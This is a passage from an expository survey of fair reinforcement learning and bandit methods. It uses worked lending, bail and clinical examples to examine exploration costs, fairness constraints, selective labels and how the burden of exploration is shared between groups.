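Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and ε is the accuracy the bank wants. The coverage q is the smallest share of decisions that any combination of state and action receives under the coin toss. With 10 states and two actions, q is 0.05 if the decisions spread evenly over the 20 combinations. If each applicant also receives 10 decisions, the maximum reward is 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, then N₀ is about 4.6 × 10¹³. The earlier version of the paper has T² where the revised one has T⁴. With T², N₀ is about 4.6 × 10¹¹, which is still more than 50 times the number of people alive.

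This number is sufficient but not necessary. With 100,000 applicants, the bank would see each combination about 50,000 times and could estimate any single transition probability with a standard error of at most 0.0022, which would probably be enough for a useful policy. The number in the proof is much larger because it allows for the worst way errors could add up across states and decisions.

Assuming that coverage is even is generous. Suppose the 10 states form a row, and a person reaches the top one only after nine successes in a row, each with probability 1/2. Only one applicant in 512 gets there, just in time for the last decision. The coverage q falls by a factor of 512, and N₀ rises to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Constraints on group averages avoid the exponential lower bound that Jabbari and colleagues proved for meritocratic fairness, but if a learner explores by coin toss, N₀ can still grow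 exponentially because q can shrink exponentially.

Wen and colleagues also prove that regret over N applicants is at most of order N^(2/3) + 1/ε², where ε is now the tolerance. The exponent comes from balancing two losses. To reach an accuracy of η, the bank must explore for a number of episodes proportional to 1/η². Afterwards it may lose about η per applicant, or Nη in total. If η is N^(−1/3), both losses are of order N^(2/3). The earlier version gives this accuracy as N^(−2/3), which must be a slip, since exploration would then take on the order of N^(4/3) episodes, more than there are applicants. Even with the correct accuracy, exploration in the example with even coverage would use up every applicant until N reached about 10³⁵.

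The regret bound compares the bank with the best policy whose disparity is at most ε/4, or 0.025 in the example, although the bank's own policy may have a disparity of up to 0.1. So the bound doesn't show that the bank gets close to the best policy it is allowed to use.

Exploration can be fair without being safe. If 66% of applicants would repay, a bank that needs 75% to break even and approves applicants by coin toss loses an average of 0.045 per applicant. It also turns away half of its good borrowers. Approving one applicant in ten at random would be just as fair and would cut the loss to a fifth, but the bank would collect repayment data five times more slowly and turn away nine in ten good borrowers.

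The coin toss is fair only when the loan itself counts as the benefit. Suppose the bank cares instead about credit scores, and repayment again adds 50 points while default subtracts 100. If 80% of A and 60% of B would repay, a loan changes the average score by +20 in A and −10 in B. A coin toss then raises A's average by 10 points and lowers B's by 5. For long-run outcomes like this, the bank doesn't know which policies are fair until it has learned something about the effects of its loans.

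### Limiting the total violation

A weaker guarantee allows violations during learning but limits their total. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, start from the position that no learner can unconditionally guarantee that it will meet the constraint over a finite number of real decisions. This is consistent with the coin-toss result because they assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, but not that the learner knows which one.

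In their model, the state is the whole population, described by its features, group membership and qualifications. An action is a complete decision rule, such as one credit-score cutoff for each group. An episode consists of H such rules in succession. They measure the accumulated violation, which they call distortion, as

distortion after K episodes = max(0, Σₖ [required fairness − fairness achieved in episode k]).

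Good episodes can offset bad ones in the sum. Yin and colleagues measure the disparity in each step as half the square of the gap between the groups. If the requirement allows a steady gap of 0.1, a bank with a gap of 0.2 in a quarter of its episodes and no gap in the rest would have a distortion of zero.

L-UCBFair is a primal-dual method, so it can repeatedly cross the fairness limit. It also uses UCB's optimistic estimates for both fairness and reward, so it may try a cutoff whose fairness is still uncertain. A method that certifies safe sets would avoid that cutoff.

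Yin and colleagues prove that regret and distortion both grow at most in proportion to H²√(d³K), ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, K is the number of episodes, and d is the number of features needed to describe how the population changes. With 10 steps and 10 features, the average distortion per episode is at most about 3,160/√K, up to constants. Average distortion can never exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative for the first 100,000 episodes. The bound falls to 1, or 0.1 per step, after 10 million episodes. Each episode is the history of an entire population, and a bank has only one population, which it can't restart.

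The theorem assumes that the population's changes, the rewards and the disparities are linear functions of known features. In the experiments, the researchers used a neural network to find suitable features before the algorithm started, so the algorithm began with some of the information it needed about the dynamics. They also assume the learner can observe everyone's qualifications at every step, including those of people it rejected.

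The experiments used simulated populations, some of them based on the Adult dataset of US census records. Policies that optimized only for the present tended to drive the groups' qualification rates apart, and one that gave demographic parity half the weight in its objective violated parity more and more over time. L-UCBFair instead learned to steer both groups towards high qualification rates. In a purely synthetic population, where generous early approvals brought high rewards at first but made people less qualified, L-UCBFair gave up the early reward. Over 2,000 rounds of training, its average loss and average disparity both declined.

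A second algorithm, R-TD3, has no guarantee. It weights disparity by τ/H at step τ, so in an episode of 150 steps disparity counts for 10% of the objective at step 15 and for all of it at the end. This design tolerates early unfairness to reach a better final state. On a task that required equal qualification rates, R-TD3 achieved a lower average loss than L-UCBFair. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real people could truly validate such methods, and that this may be ethically fraught. They also acknowledge that decision-makers may struggle to justify violations to the people affected.

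### Equality at every step

Averages over time can hide long periods of unequal treatment. With γ at 0.9, a bank could refuse everyone in B the first five times they apply and approve all of them from then on. B's weighted approval rate would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the bank approved 59% of A throughout, it would satisfy Wen and colleagues' version of demographic parity almost exactly.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require demographic parity or equality of opportunity at each step of an episode. A bank using this method still plans for its total reward over the episode. The constraint protects people at every stage of their dealings with the bank, but it doesn't address harm that equal approval rates can cause later. Deng and colleagues say that the harm described in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* arises because the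 institution's reward doesn't match people's well-being, and that their constraint can't solve this.

The algorithm approves every type of applicant with probability at least k^(−1/3) in episode k. It therefore approves everyone in the first episode, and the minimum probability falls to 10% by episode 1,000 and 1% by episode 1,000,000. It also loosens the fairness constraint to allow for errors in its estimates, then tightens it as data come in.

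They prove that after some threshold episode, the violation in episode k, averaged over its steps, is at most of order k^(−1/3) times √(H|S|), ignoring logarithms. The bound applies to each episode separately, so good episodes can't offset bad ones. But it shrinks slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many episodes. The constraint also restricts little early on. With 10 states, two actions, 10 steps, a failure probability of 0.05 and one person from each group per episode, the algorithm permits a gap of more than 1 in its estimated approval rates for roughly the first 900,000 episodes, even if the data spread evenly over all states and actions. No gap can be larger than 1. The permitted gap takes over 100 million episodes to fall to 0.1.

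The word "stepwise" refers to the steps within an episode. The constraint need not hold at every step of learning, and people who apply early get no useful guarantee of equality.

The theorem also assumes that people can move from any state to any other in one step, with at least some fixed probability. For credit scores, this would mean someone could go from the bottom score to the top after a single decision. The training data must also include every person's qualification status, although the policy doesn't use it.

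Deng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated applicants with five FICO score levels and eight steps per episode. They gave the decision-maker a strong bias by having a repaid loan earn 0.1 times the borrower's score and a default cost 0.9 times the score in one group, and reversing these figures in the other. At a given level of reward, the algorithm violated the fairness constraint less than a method that only added a penalty for unfairness, and its results varied less across five runs. Its violation stabilized during more than 260,000 episodes of training.

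### Avoiding violations in every episode

The strongest recent result returns to the standard of safe exploration. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove that, with high probability, their algorithm satisfies the fairness constraint in every episode. The algorithm extends a single-task method by Satija and colleagues (2023) to several tasks at once.

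The algorithm uses a policy only if the constraint would hold even under unfavourable estimation errors. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, and a policy's estimated average benefit is 0.60 ± 0.02 for group A and 0.57 ± 0.06 for group B. The estimated gap is 0.03, but the true gap could be as large as 0.62 − 0.51 = 0.11, so the algorithm rejects the policy. Once B's margin shrinks to 0.04, the gap can be at most 0.09 and the algorithm can use the policy. This takes about 2.25 times as much data on B, which can delay better policies for everyone if B is a small group.

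Song and colleagues assume that the algorithm starts with a policy whose disparity is known to be at most ε₀, which is smaller than the tolerance ε. The algorithm uses this policy until it has enough data to show that the policy's disparity is below the midpoint of ε₀ and ε. It then chooses among all the policies that pass the test, adding a bonus for visiting states it knows little about. Unlike the coin-toss plan, it can switch to better policies while it is still learning.

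Its regret over K episodes grows as √K instead of K^(2/3). At a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are still large. With two groups, one task, 10 states, two actions, 10 steps and a difference of 0.1 between ε and ε₀, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 8 billion episodes, even without its hidden constants and logarithms. The bound is also inversely proportional to the difference between ε and ε₀, so learning is much slower when the starting policy barely meets the fairness constraint.

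The starting policy is the hardest part to supply. Song and colleagues measure fairness by the groups' total rewards, which depend on both the decisions and how people respond to them. Deciding by coin toss may not equalise these totals, for the same reason that it didn't equalise credit scores. Refusing everyone might, if refusals do no harm, but the bank would then start by making no loans. The bank could use old data to find a better starting policy, provided people still respond to loans as they did when it collected the data.

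The supporting experiment used RiverSwim, a standard toy problem in which a swimmer moves along a row of states against a current. Song and colleagues gave two groups different currents and set two tasks. The first rewarded the swimmer for reaching the far end of seven states, and the second for passing the third state. The earlier single-task method, trained on the first task, was about as fair as the new algorithm on that task but clearly unfair on the second. The new algorithm earned a high reward on the first task without significant fairness violations on either. For a bank, this suggests that a policy certified as fair in its approvals could still be unfair in a closely related decision, such as setting credit limits.

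The number of constraints also grows when groups overlap, a problem that *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) addresses. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, and a bank may have little data on most of them.

### Different rules for different groups

In their main forms, the methods of Wen, Yin, Deng, Song and their colleagues all let the decision-maker apply different rules to different groups. Two people with the same repayment estimate may have different chances of getting a loan because they belong to different groups. In the United States, such a policy could face a claim of disparate treatment.

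Deng and colleagues say their technique also works with a single rule for both groups, if a decision-maker needs one. But this leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best fair policy may earn less or give fewer people a loan. In the loan simulation, the policy that ignored race and had no fairness constraint produced a disparity of 0.42. A coin toss avoids the legal problem during exploration because it ignores group membership, but the policy that replaces it may take membership into account.

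## Can unfairness be measured when rejected applicants' outcomes are unseen?

The learning algorithms of Yin and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues require data on whether each applicant is qualified, including those the bank rejects. A real bank doesn't have this data. To check equality of opportunity, it needs one number it lacks for each group, the share of applicants who would repay if everyone got a loan.

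### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction for evaluating a model without knowing the outcomes of rejected applicants. It requires that cases be assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, and that some decision-makers be more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a model would release only 70. From the 90 people whose outcomes are known, the researcher removes the 20 whom the model rates riskiest. If 7 of the remaining 70 failed to appear in court, the model's failure rate is 7% of all cases. The researcher can compare this with the record of a stricter judge who releases 70 in 100. The comparison allows for judges who act on information missing from the data.

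Contraction assumes that the model would also have jailed the ten people the lenient judge jailed. It can't evaluate a model that would release more people than that judge did. It measures failures rather than fairness, but a lenient judge's cases do narrow down how many defendants would appear in court if released. If 78 of the 90 released defendants appeared, then between 78 and 88 of all 100 would have appeared if released. The model releases 63 of the defendants who would appear, or between 72% and 81% of them. A researcher could calculate this range for each group.

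The range widens quickly when a model would approve people whom nobody approved before. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls this problem from consulting for a microlender. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had refused. Suppose our hypothetical bank considers a model that would approve 10% of applicants whom its officers refused. If they all repay, the bank gains 0.025 per applicant overall, and if they all default, it loses 0.075.

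D'Amour also explains newer results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a randomised trial can measure some differences exactly. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applications either to officers working alone or to officers who see a model's advice. In the first arm, 54% of all applicants get a loan and repay it, and in the second, 58% do. Randomisation makes the share of applicants who would repay the same in both arms, apart from chance. So the share of applicants who are good borrowers but get refused is four percentage points lower with the advised officers, however many good borrowers there are in total. The bank could repeat this calculation within each group. But it still couldn't compare the groups' approval rates among good borrowers, because four points is a larger fraction of the good borrowers in a group that has fewer of them, and the bank doesn't know how many each group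 has.

### Why approved applicants always show zero disparity

Many lenders have only one decision rule and no lenient officer to compare it with. Valdrighi and colleagues study this situation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, using a Markov decision process (MDP).

For equality of opportunity, a disparity calculated only from approved applicants is always zero. The criterion compares the share of people in each group who would repay and got a loan, out of all those who would repay. Among approved applicants, that share is 100% in both groups. A bank that approves 67% of the good borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B will therefore calculate a disparity of 1 − 1 = 0. If a learning algorithm penalises this number, the penalty never applies.

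Borrowers' repayment data can also mislead a bank about qualification parity, which requires an equal share of qualified people in each group. This criterion depends on the population that a policy produces rather than on the decisions themselves. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the true gap is 0.20. But if the bank selects borrowers so that 80% of those from each group repay, it will see no gap among them.

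### How prediction errors distort the gap

The bank could instead predict what rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues use the real outcome for everyone the bank approves and a model's prediction for everyone it rejects. Let r be a group's rejection rate, and let ε be the average amount by which the model overrates the group's rejected applicants. For qualification parity,

observed gap = true gap + (r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B).

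Suppose 70% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B would repay, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The bank rejects 30% of A and 60% of B, and its model overestimates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 points in both groups. The bank therefore estimates that 73% of A and 66% of B would repay, a gap of 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 points. The same error raises the estimate for B twice as much because the bank rejects twice the share of applicants in that group.

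This gives a learning algorithm a harmful way to reduce the observed gap. If it rejected everyone in B and the model's error stayed the same, the observed gap would fall to 0.03 even though nobody's chance of repaying had improved.

For equality of opportunity, the error multiplies each group's approval rate instead of adding to the gap. Suppose the bank approves 80% of the good borrowers in A and 60% of those in B, who make up 56% of all applicants in A and 36% in B. The bank divides these shares by its inflated estimates of the share of good borrowers, 73% and 66%, and gets approval rates of 0.77 and 0.55. The true gap of 0.20 looks like 0.22. The same model makes one kind of unfairness look smaller and another look larger, so a bank can't assume that its estimate errs on the safe side.

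### Overlap and the error bound

Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the observed gap and the error term are each at most ω/2. With a tolerance of 0.05, each must be at most 0.025. The error term in the example is 0.03 in size, which is too large. The bank doesn't know whether the two groups' errors cancel, so it has to add them. It then needs 0.3 × ε + 0.6 × ε to be at most 0.025, so the model's average error on rejected applicants, ε, can be at most about 0.028. The bank can meet this condition by improving the model or by rejecting fewer people.

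The error on rejected applicants can't be observed directly, but inverse propensity weighting can estimate it from approved applicants by reweighting them to resemble the rejected ones. This requires overlap, which means that every kind of applicant the current policy might reject must have had some chance of approval under that policy or an earlier one. If a bank now always rejects one kind of applicant, the overlap condition still holds for that kind if the bank approved some of them last year.

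Pooling earlier policies should also keep the weights small, because the formula uses the probability that at least one policy would approve an applicant. If each of ten policies approves some kind of applicant with probability 10%, that probability is 65%. But the formula suits a fixed pool of people who face every policy. If each person applies only once, the data contain 10% of such applicants, and the formula gives them about 15% of the weight they need relative to applicants whom every policy approves.

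The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the bank approves more people. The margin is proportional to √d₂, where d₂ is the average squared weight. If approved and rejected applicants have the same mix of features, d₂ is 1. If 90% of approved applicants have long credit histories and 90% of rejected ones have short histories, the weights are 1/9 for long histories and 9 for short ones, d₂ is about 8.1, and the margin nearly triples.

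In the paper's main text, the margin shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of people approved. The theorem it relies on, quoted in the appendix, gives a slower rate of N^(−3/8), so halving the margin takes more than six times as many approvals, rather than four times. The difference matters because the guarantee needs so much data. With a linear model of about 12 parameters, 95% confidence and the best possible d₂ of 1, the margin is about 0.20 after 100,000 approvals in a group. Reducing it to 0.028 would take about 28 million approvals.

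The proof also has a gap, because it limits how far the model can overrate rejected applicants but not how far it can underrate them, and either error can hide a disparity. A two-sided bound would probably fix this.

### How SELLF uses exploration

SELLF, the algorithm that Valdrighi and colleagues propose, adds two penalties to PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and doesn't try to certify each policy before using it. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. The first penalty applies whenever the observed disparity exceeds ω/2. The second multiplies each group's rejection rate by the group's average squared weight, so it is largest when the policy rejects many people of kinds the bank has seldom approved.

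The algorithm can lower the second penalty by approving more of those people, which also provides the data needed to improve the predictions. Kilbertus and colleagues had shown why a learner needs to explore to some extent, and here the uncertainty about fairness determines where it explores.

The strength of the second penalty needs careful tuning. Valdrighi and colleagues varied it in a lending simulation with accuracy parity, which requires the bank to make the right decision equally often in both groups. Without the penalty, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group rose above 150, compared with about 10 in the other group. A penalty strength of 0.1 gave the lowest true disparity. Doubling the strength gave the highest disparity, because the policy approved too many people who defaulted, and these mistakes were more common in the group with fewer good borrowers.

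### Results in lending, bail and schools

The main lending test used credit scores from 1 to 10 based on FICO data. A score rose by one after repayment, fell by one after default and stayed the same after a refusal. The bank broke even at a repayment rate of 0.8. The fairness target was a disparity of at most 0.05 under equality of opportunity. Valdrighi and colleagues compared SELLF with plain PPO, two algorithms for long-term fairness (POCAR and ELBERT) and a general method for constrained learning (FOCOPS). They also gave one version of POCAR the true outcomes of rejected applicants.

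The published rewards include the 1,000 units each lender started with, so the last column subtracts them.

| Method | Average true disparity | Reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 630 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 627 |
| POCAR with the true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 246 |
| SELLF with a cutoff | 0.05 | 1,326 | 326 |

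The three fairness methods without access to the true outcomes did little better than plain PPO, and one did worse, because the disparity they could calculate from approved applicants was always zero. SELLF met the target without seeing rejected applicants' outcomes, but it earned about 61% less profit than PPO, although the published totals make the loss look like only 23%.

Surprisingly, SELLF did better on both fairness and profit than a method that had more information. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that SELLF approved more people, including riskier ones. Chance could also explain the result, since they trained each algorithm only once. Each average comes from ten runs of the same trained policy, and those runs don't show how much the results would vary if the policy were retrained.

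The bail simulation used data on defendants from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts, and accuracy parity as the criterion. SELLF's disparity was just under 0.05, compared with 0.09 for PPO and 0.08 for POCAR with the true outcomes. The version of SELLF with a cutoff had the lowest disparity, at 0.02. No method gained anything over its starting 1,000, because releasing someone who reoffended lost nine times what a successful release gained. When the researchers switched to equality of opportunity, FOCOPS and SELLF with a cutoff both reached zero disparity by releasing essentially nobody, which Valdrighi and colleagues concede might not be ethical. A better estimate of disparity can't prevent this result, because the disparity really is zero.

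The third simulation used data from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. The decision-maker chose students for a preparatory course, and the goal was qualification parity in passing the exam. No method reduced the disparity to 0.05. SELLF and POCAR with the true outcomes came closest, at 0.12, while PPO had 0.15. Missing outcomes can't have been the main obstacle, because POCAR fell short even with all of them. Students' chances of passing depended mostly on their starting circumstances, which the course could change only a little. The same limit was more severe in the lending simulation under qualification parity, where every method finished with a disparity of 0.42.

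Under accuracy parity, SELLF did worse than plain PPO in lending. Its disparity rose from 0.05 to 0.08 over time, while PPO's averaged 0.04. A bank that maximises profit already tries to approve exactly the people who will repay, which is what accuracy parity rewards. SELLF probably did worse because it approved extra applicants to improve its predictions, and some of them defaulted.

### When the assumptions fail

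The overlap assumption fails for people whom every past decision-maker would refuse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable, because the data never include outcomes for people whom humans find easy to reject.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested a mild violation with the cutoff version of SELLF, which rejects anyone whose chance of approval is below 25%. This version still met the lending target. But there were only 20 kinds of applicants (ten scores in each of two groups), and the policies used early in training had probably approved some of each. The problem is much harder for a bank that has never lent to people without a credit history.

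Hidden factors cause errors that more data can't reduce. They matter once loan officers can overrule SELLF, but not while SELLF makes every decision, because it uses only recorded features. Suppose officers reject people with court judgments that the bank doesn't record. Among applicants who look identical in the data, 80% of those approved repay, but only 50% of those rejected would. A model trained on the approved applicants overestimates the repayment rate of the rejected ones by 0.3. If officers reject 30% of group A and 60% of group B, and A's true qualification rate is 0.10 higher than B's, the measured gap is 0.10 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.01.

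Medicine has the same difficulty. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' judgments affect whether anyone observes the outcome. Doctors may also act on bedside observations they don't record. The paper concludes that weighting and prediction can't supply the true outcome when nobody observed it, and that the assumptions behind these methods are hard to justify in this setting.

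SELLF also assumes that people with the same features always have the same chance of repaying. In a recession, that chance might fall from 0.6 to 0.5 for people with a certain credit score. The bank would soon notice the drop among people it often approves, but it would keep overestimating repayment among those it seldom approves, because most of its data on them would predate the recession. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining the model periodically, but this requires recent loans to people the bank would rather reject, so the bank has to keep exploring.

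### Using historical records alone

A court or hospital may be unable to try out a policy just to learn from it. Valdrighi and colleagues leave adapting their algorithm to historical data for future work, but other researchers already measure disparity from such data. These other methods differ mainly in what they assume about the people who were turned away.

The most convenient assumption is that the recorded features include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, use this assumption to find how much disparity can vary among models with about the same overall performance. A bank could use their method to replace its model with a fairer one that performs about as well. They test the method on credit scoring and on predicting reoffending. *Identification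 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Its method also needs this kind of assumption, along with strict overlap, to give exact answers. If a judge saw information that isn't in the data, the method can give only a range of possible answers.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting such ranges openly. The researcher states how different rejected and approved applicants could plausibly be, then calculates the best and worst cases. The bank approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in A and 100 of 1,000 in B, and 80% of those approved in each group repaid. With no assumptions about rejected applicants, it could have approved anywhere from 44% to 100% of the good borrowers in A and from 8% to 100% of those in B. If rejected applicants in each group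 would repay at between half the rate of approved ones and the same rate, the ranges narrow to 50% to 67% for A and 10% to 18% for B. The bank still doesn't know the exact disparity, but if the assumption is right, the share of good borrowers it approved is at least 32 percentage points lower in B than in A.

Randomly assigning cases to decision-makers can replace some of these assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assigned decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a person is approved but not whether they would repay. It calls earlier uses of this idea largely heuristic and works out when the records are enough to determine a model's error rate.

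*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses differences between judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, a "supremely lenient" judge who released nearly everyone would see a misconduct rate close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper plots the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extends the trend to 100%. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 24%, 27% and 30%, a straight line gives 33% for everyone. In New York City, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The paper estimates that 4.2 points of this gap reflected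 unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) applies the method to an algorithm whose inputs excluded race, using 595,186 New York cases from 268 judges. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, the algorithm would have recommended release 7.9 points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower. That estimate could be nonzero because judges, rather than the algorithm, had decided whom to release.

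Most of this disparity was among defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that the algorithm would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have complied, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An audit based on equality of opportunity, which compares only defendants who would have complied, could therefore have missed the disparity even with the right correction for missing outcomes.

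The same extrapolation can help build a fairer algorithm. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) adjust each input, such as prior convictions, by removing the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. The adjustment removed this gap, and correcting for the missing outcomes helped cut the mean squared error by 12.1%. But the adjustment uses race explicitly, so it could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

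Lenders would find this method harder to use because they approve fewer people. Suppose 92% of borrowers repay when officers approve 20% of a group, and 84% repay when officers approve 40%. Extending this trend in a straight line gives a repayment rate of 60% for the whole group, which would mean that the more generous officers approve 56% of the applicants who would repay. But repayment could fall faster among the people no officer approves. If the true rate for the whole group were 45%, the more generous officers would be approving 75% of the applicants who would repay. The bank could find out by having one officer approve nearly everyone, but this would require exploration through extra loans.

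## Who bears the cost of exploration, and can it be avoided?

If a bank has one officer approve nearly everyone to learn who would repay, that officer's applicants suffer the extra defaults, while later applicants benefit from what the bank learns. The same can happen between groups when a decision-maker tests an option on one group and uses the results for another.

### When one group's tests serve another

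*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies bandits in which each group has a set of available options, and some options are shared between groups. Baek and Farias are concerned with fairness to the groups that receive the options, whereas meritocratic fairness protects the options competing to be chosen.

Suppose a clinic treats two groups of patients, A and B. Both can take a shared drug that works for 50% of patients. Group A also has a drug that works for 60%, and group B has one that works for 61%. The clinic doesn't know the shared drug's success rate, so it has to test it. If T is the number of patients, the long-run minimum number of tests that group A would need on its own is

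log T / KL(0.50, 0.60), where KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL measures how quickly results distinguish a success rate of p from one of q. For group A it is 0.0204, so that group needs 49 log T tests. Each test loses an average of 0.10 successful treatments, for a total of 4.9 log T. Group B needs 40.3 log T tests, because 0.61 is further from 0.50 than 0.60 is. Each loses an average of 0.11, for a total of 4.4 log T. With a million patients, log T is 13.8, so group A would lose about 68 successful treatments and group B about 61.

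If the clinic pools its results, 49 log T tests are enough for both groups. Total regret is lowest if A takes all of them, because a difference of one percentage point between the groups' alternatives means each test adds less regret in A. A then loses as much as it would have alone, while B loses almost nothing.

A clinic that uses an ordinary UCB algorithm gets this result without intending it. The algorithm gives the shared drug to group A whenever the drug's upper confidence bound is above 0.60, but to group B only when the bound is above 0.61. Each test on A usually lowers the bound before it reaches 0.61. Early on, a run of good results could push the bound above 0.61, so B would take some of the tests, but B's share falls towards zero in the long run.

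Baek and Farias prove that whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimises total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off sharing data than learning alone.

### Bargaining over the cost

To divide the burden of exploration more fairly, Baek and Farias use the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It maximises the product of the groups' gains, where a group's gain is the regret it would have had alone minus its regret under the shared policy. The policy with the least total regret leaves one group with no gain, so its product is zero, the worst possible score.

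Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions. No other outcome can help one party without hurting another, and parties in identical positions gain equally. The outcome also stays the same if one party measures its gains in different units, or if alternatives that were not chosen are removed.

In the clinic, the solution gives 59% of the tests to A and 41% to B. Each group then gets half of the most it could gain while leaving the other group at least as well off as that group would be alone. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead aims to minimise the regret of the group with the most regret, which would make the two groups' losses equal here.

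| How the clinic divides the tests | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.90 log T | 4.43 log T | 9.33 log T |
| Least total regret | 4.90 log T | about 0 | 4.90 log T |
| Nash bargaining | 2.88 log T | 2.22 log T | 5.10 log T |
| Smallest regret for the worst-off group | 2.57 log T | 2.57 log T | 5.13 log T |

Bargaining raises total regret by about 4%. Baek and Farias measure the price of fairness differently, as the share of the groups' combined savings that bargaining gives up. In the clinic, the savings fall from 4.43 to 4.23 log T, so the price of fairness is 4.5%. Their general theorem guarantees only that it is at most 17% here.

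The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. If every group has the same maximum possible gain, the price of fairness is at most 25% with 4 groups and 81% with 100. In randomly generated problems, the median price fell from 7.3% with 3 groups to 1.5% with 50. But in problems designed so that one well-supplied group shared a different poor option with each of the others, it rose from 33% to 52%.

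The bargaining solution does not depend on group size, so a division that looks balanced between groups can be very unequal between patients. Suppose only 1% of the clinic's million patients are in group A. The long-run formula still assigns group A 59% of the 677 tests, so about 4% of its 10,000 members receive the worse drug, compared with fewer than one in 3,500 patients in group B.

PF-UCB, the algorithm that carries out the solution, tests much the same treatments as ordinary UCB but changes who receives them. It uses its current estimates to calculate each group's share of the tests. When a patient arrives, it tests a treatment only if that treatment has the highest upper bound for some group and the patient's group hasn't yet taken its share. Otherwise, the patient gets the treatment that looks best.

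Baek and Farias simulated two groups that shared an option worth 0. The first group also had a private option worth 0.5, and the second had one worth 0.7. Under ordinary UCB, the second group almost stopped testing the shared option after about 200 of the 3,000 rounds. PF-UCB kept both groups testing it but raised total regret by 4.7%.

They also applied their method to data on 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. The decision was whether to give a low, medium or high dose. The table shows each racial group's regret as a multiple of log T.

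| Group | Learning alone | Least total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Minimizing total regret would leave group C with 90% of it. Bargaining would reduce that share to 68% and raise total regret by only 1%. It would also leave group A with no regret, because A has little to save and the Nash solution weighs proportional gains. When the researchers divided patients by age instead, bargaining slightly increased the savings of people under 70, who had gained least, and raised total regret by about 2%.

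These are long-run calculations from a model that Baek and Farias fitted to the dataset, so they don't show what would happen in a trial of ordinary length. Baek and Farias add that whether the fair policy is preferable depends on the application. Their method takes each group's options as given. If group A has worse drugs because nobody developed better ones for it, dividing the tests more evenly doesn't correct that.

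### Free riders and side payments

Separate decision-makers can also learn from each other's experiments. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare a learner who explores alone with a free rider who watches others explore. The lone learner's regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the free rider's can stay below a constant.

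The free rider benefits because the other learner has to keep testing every option. If those tests reduce the free rider's chance of a mistake in round t to 1/t², it makes fewer than two mistakes on average, no matter how many rounds it plays. In the simplest setting, the free rider can copy the other learner's most frequent choice without seeing any results, because a competent learner eventually chooses the best option most of the time. A small lender could try this by watching which kinds of applicants a competitor keeps approving.

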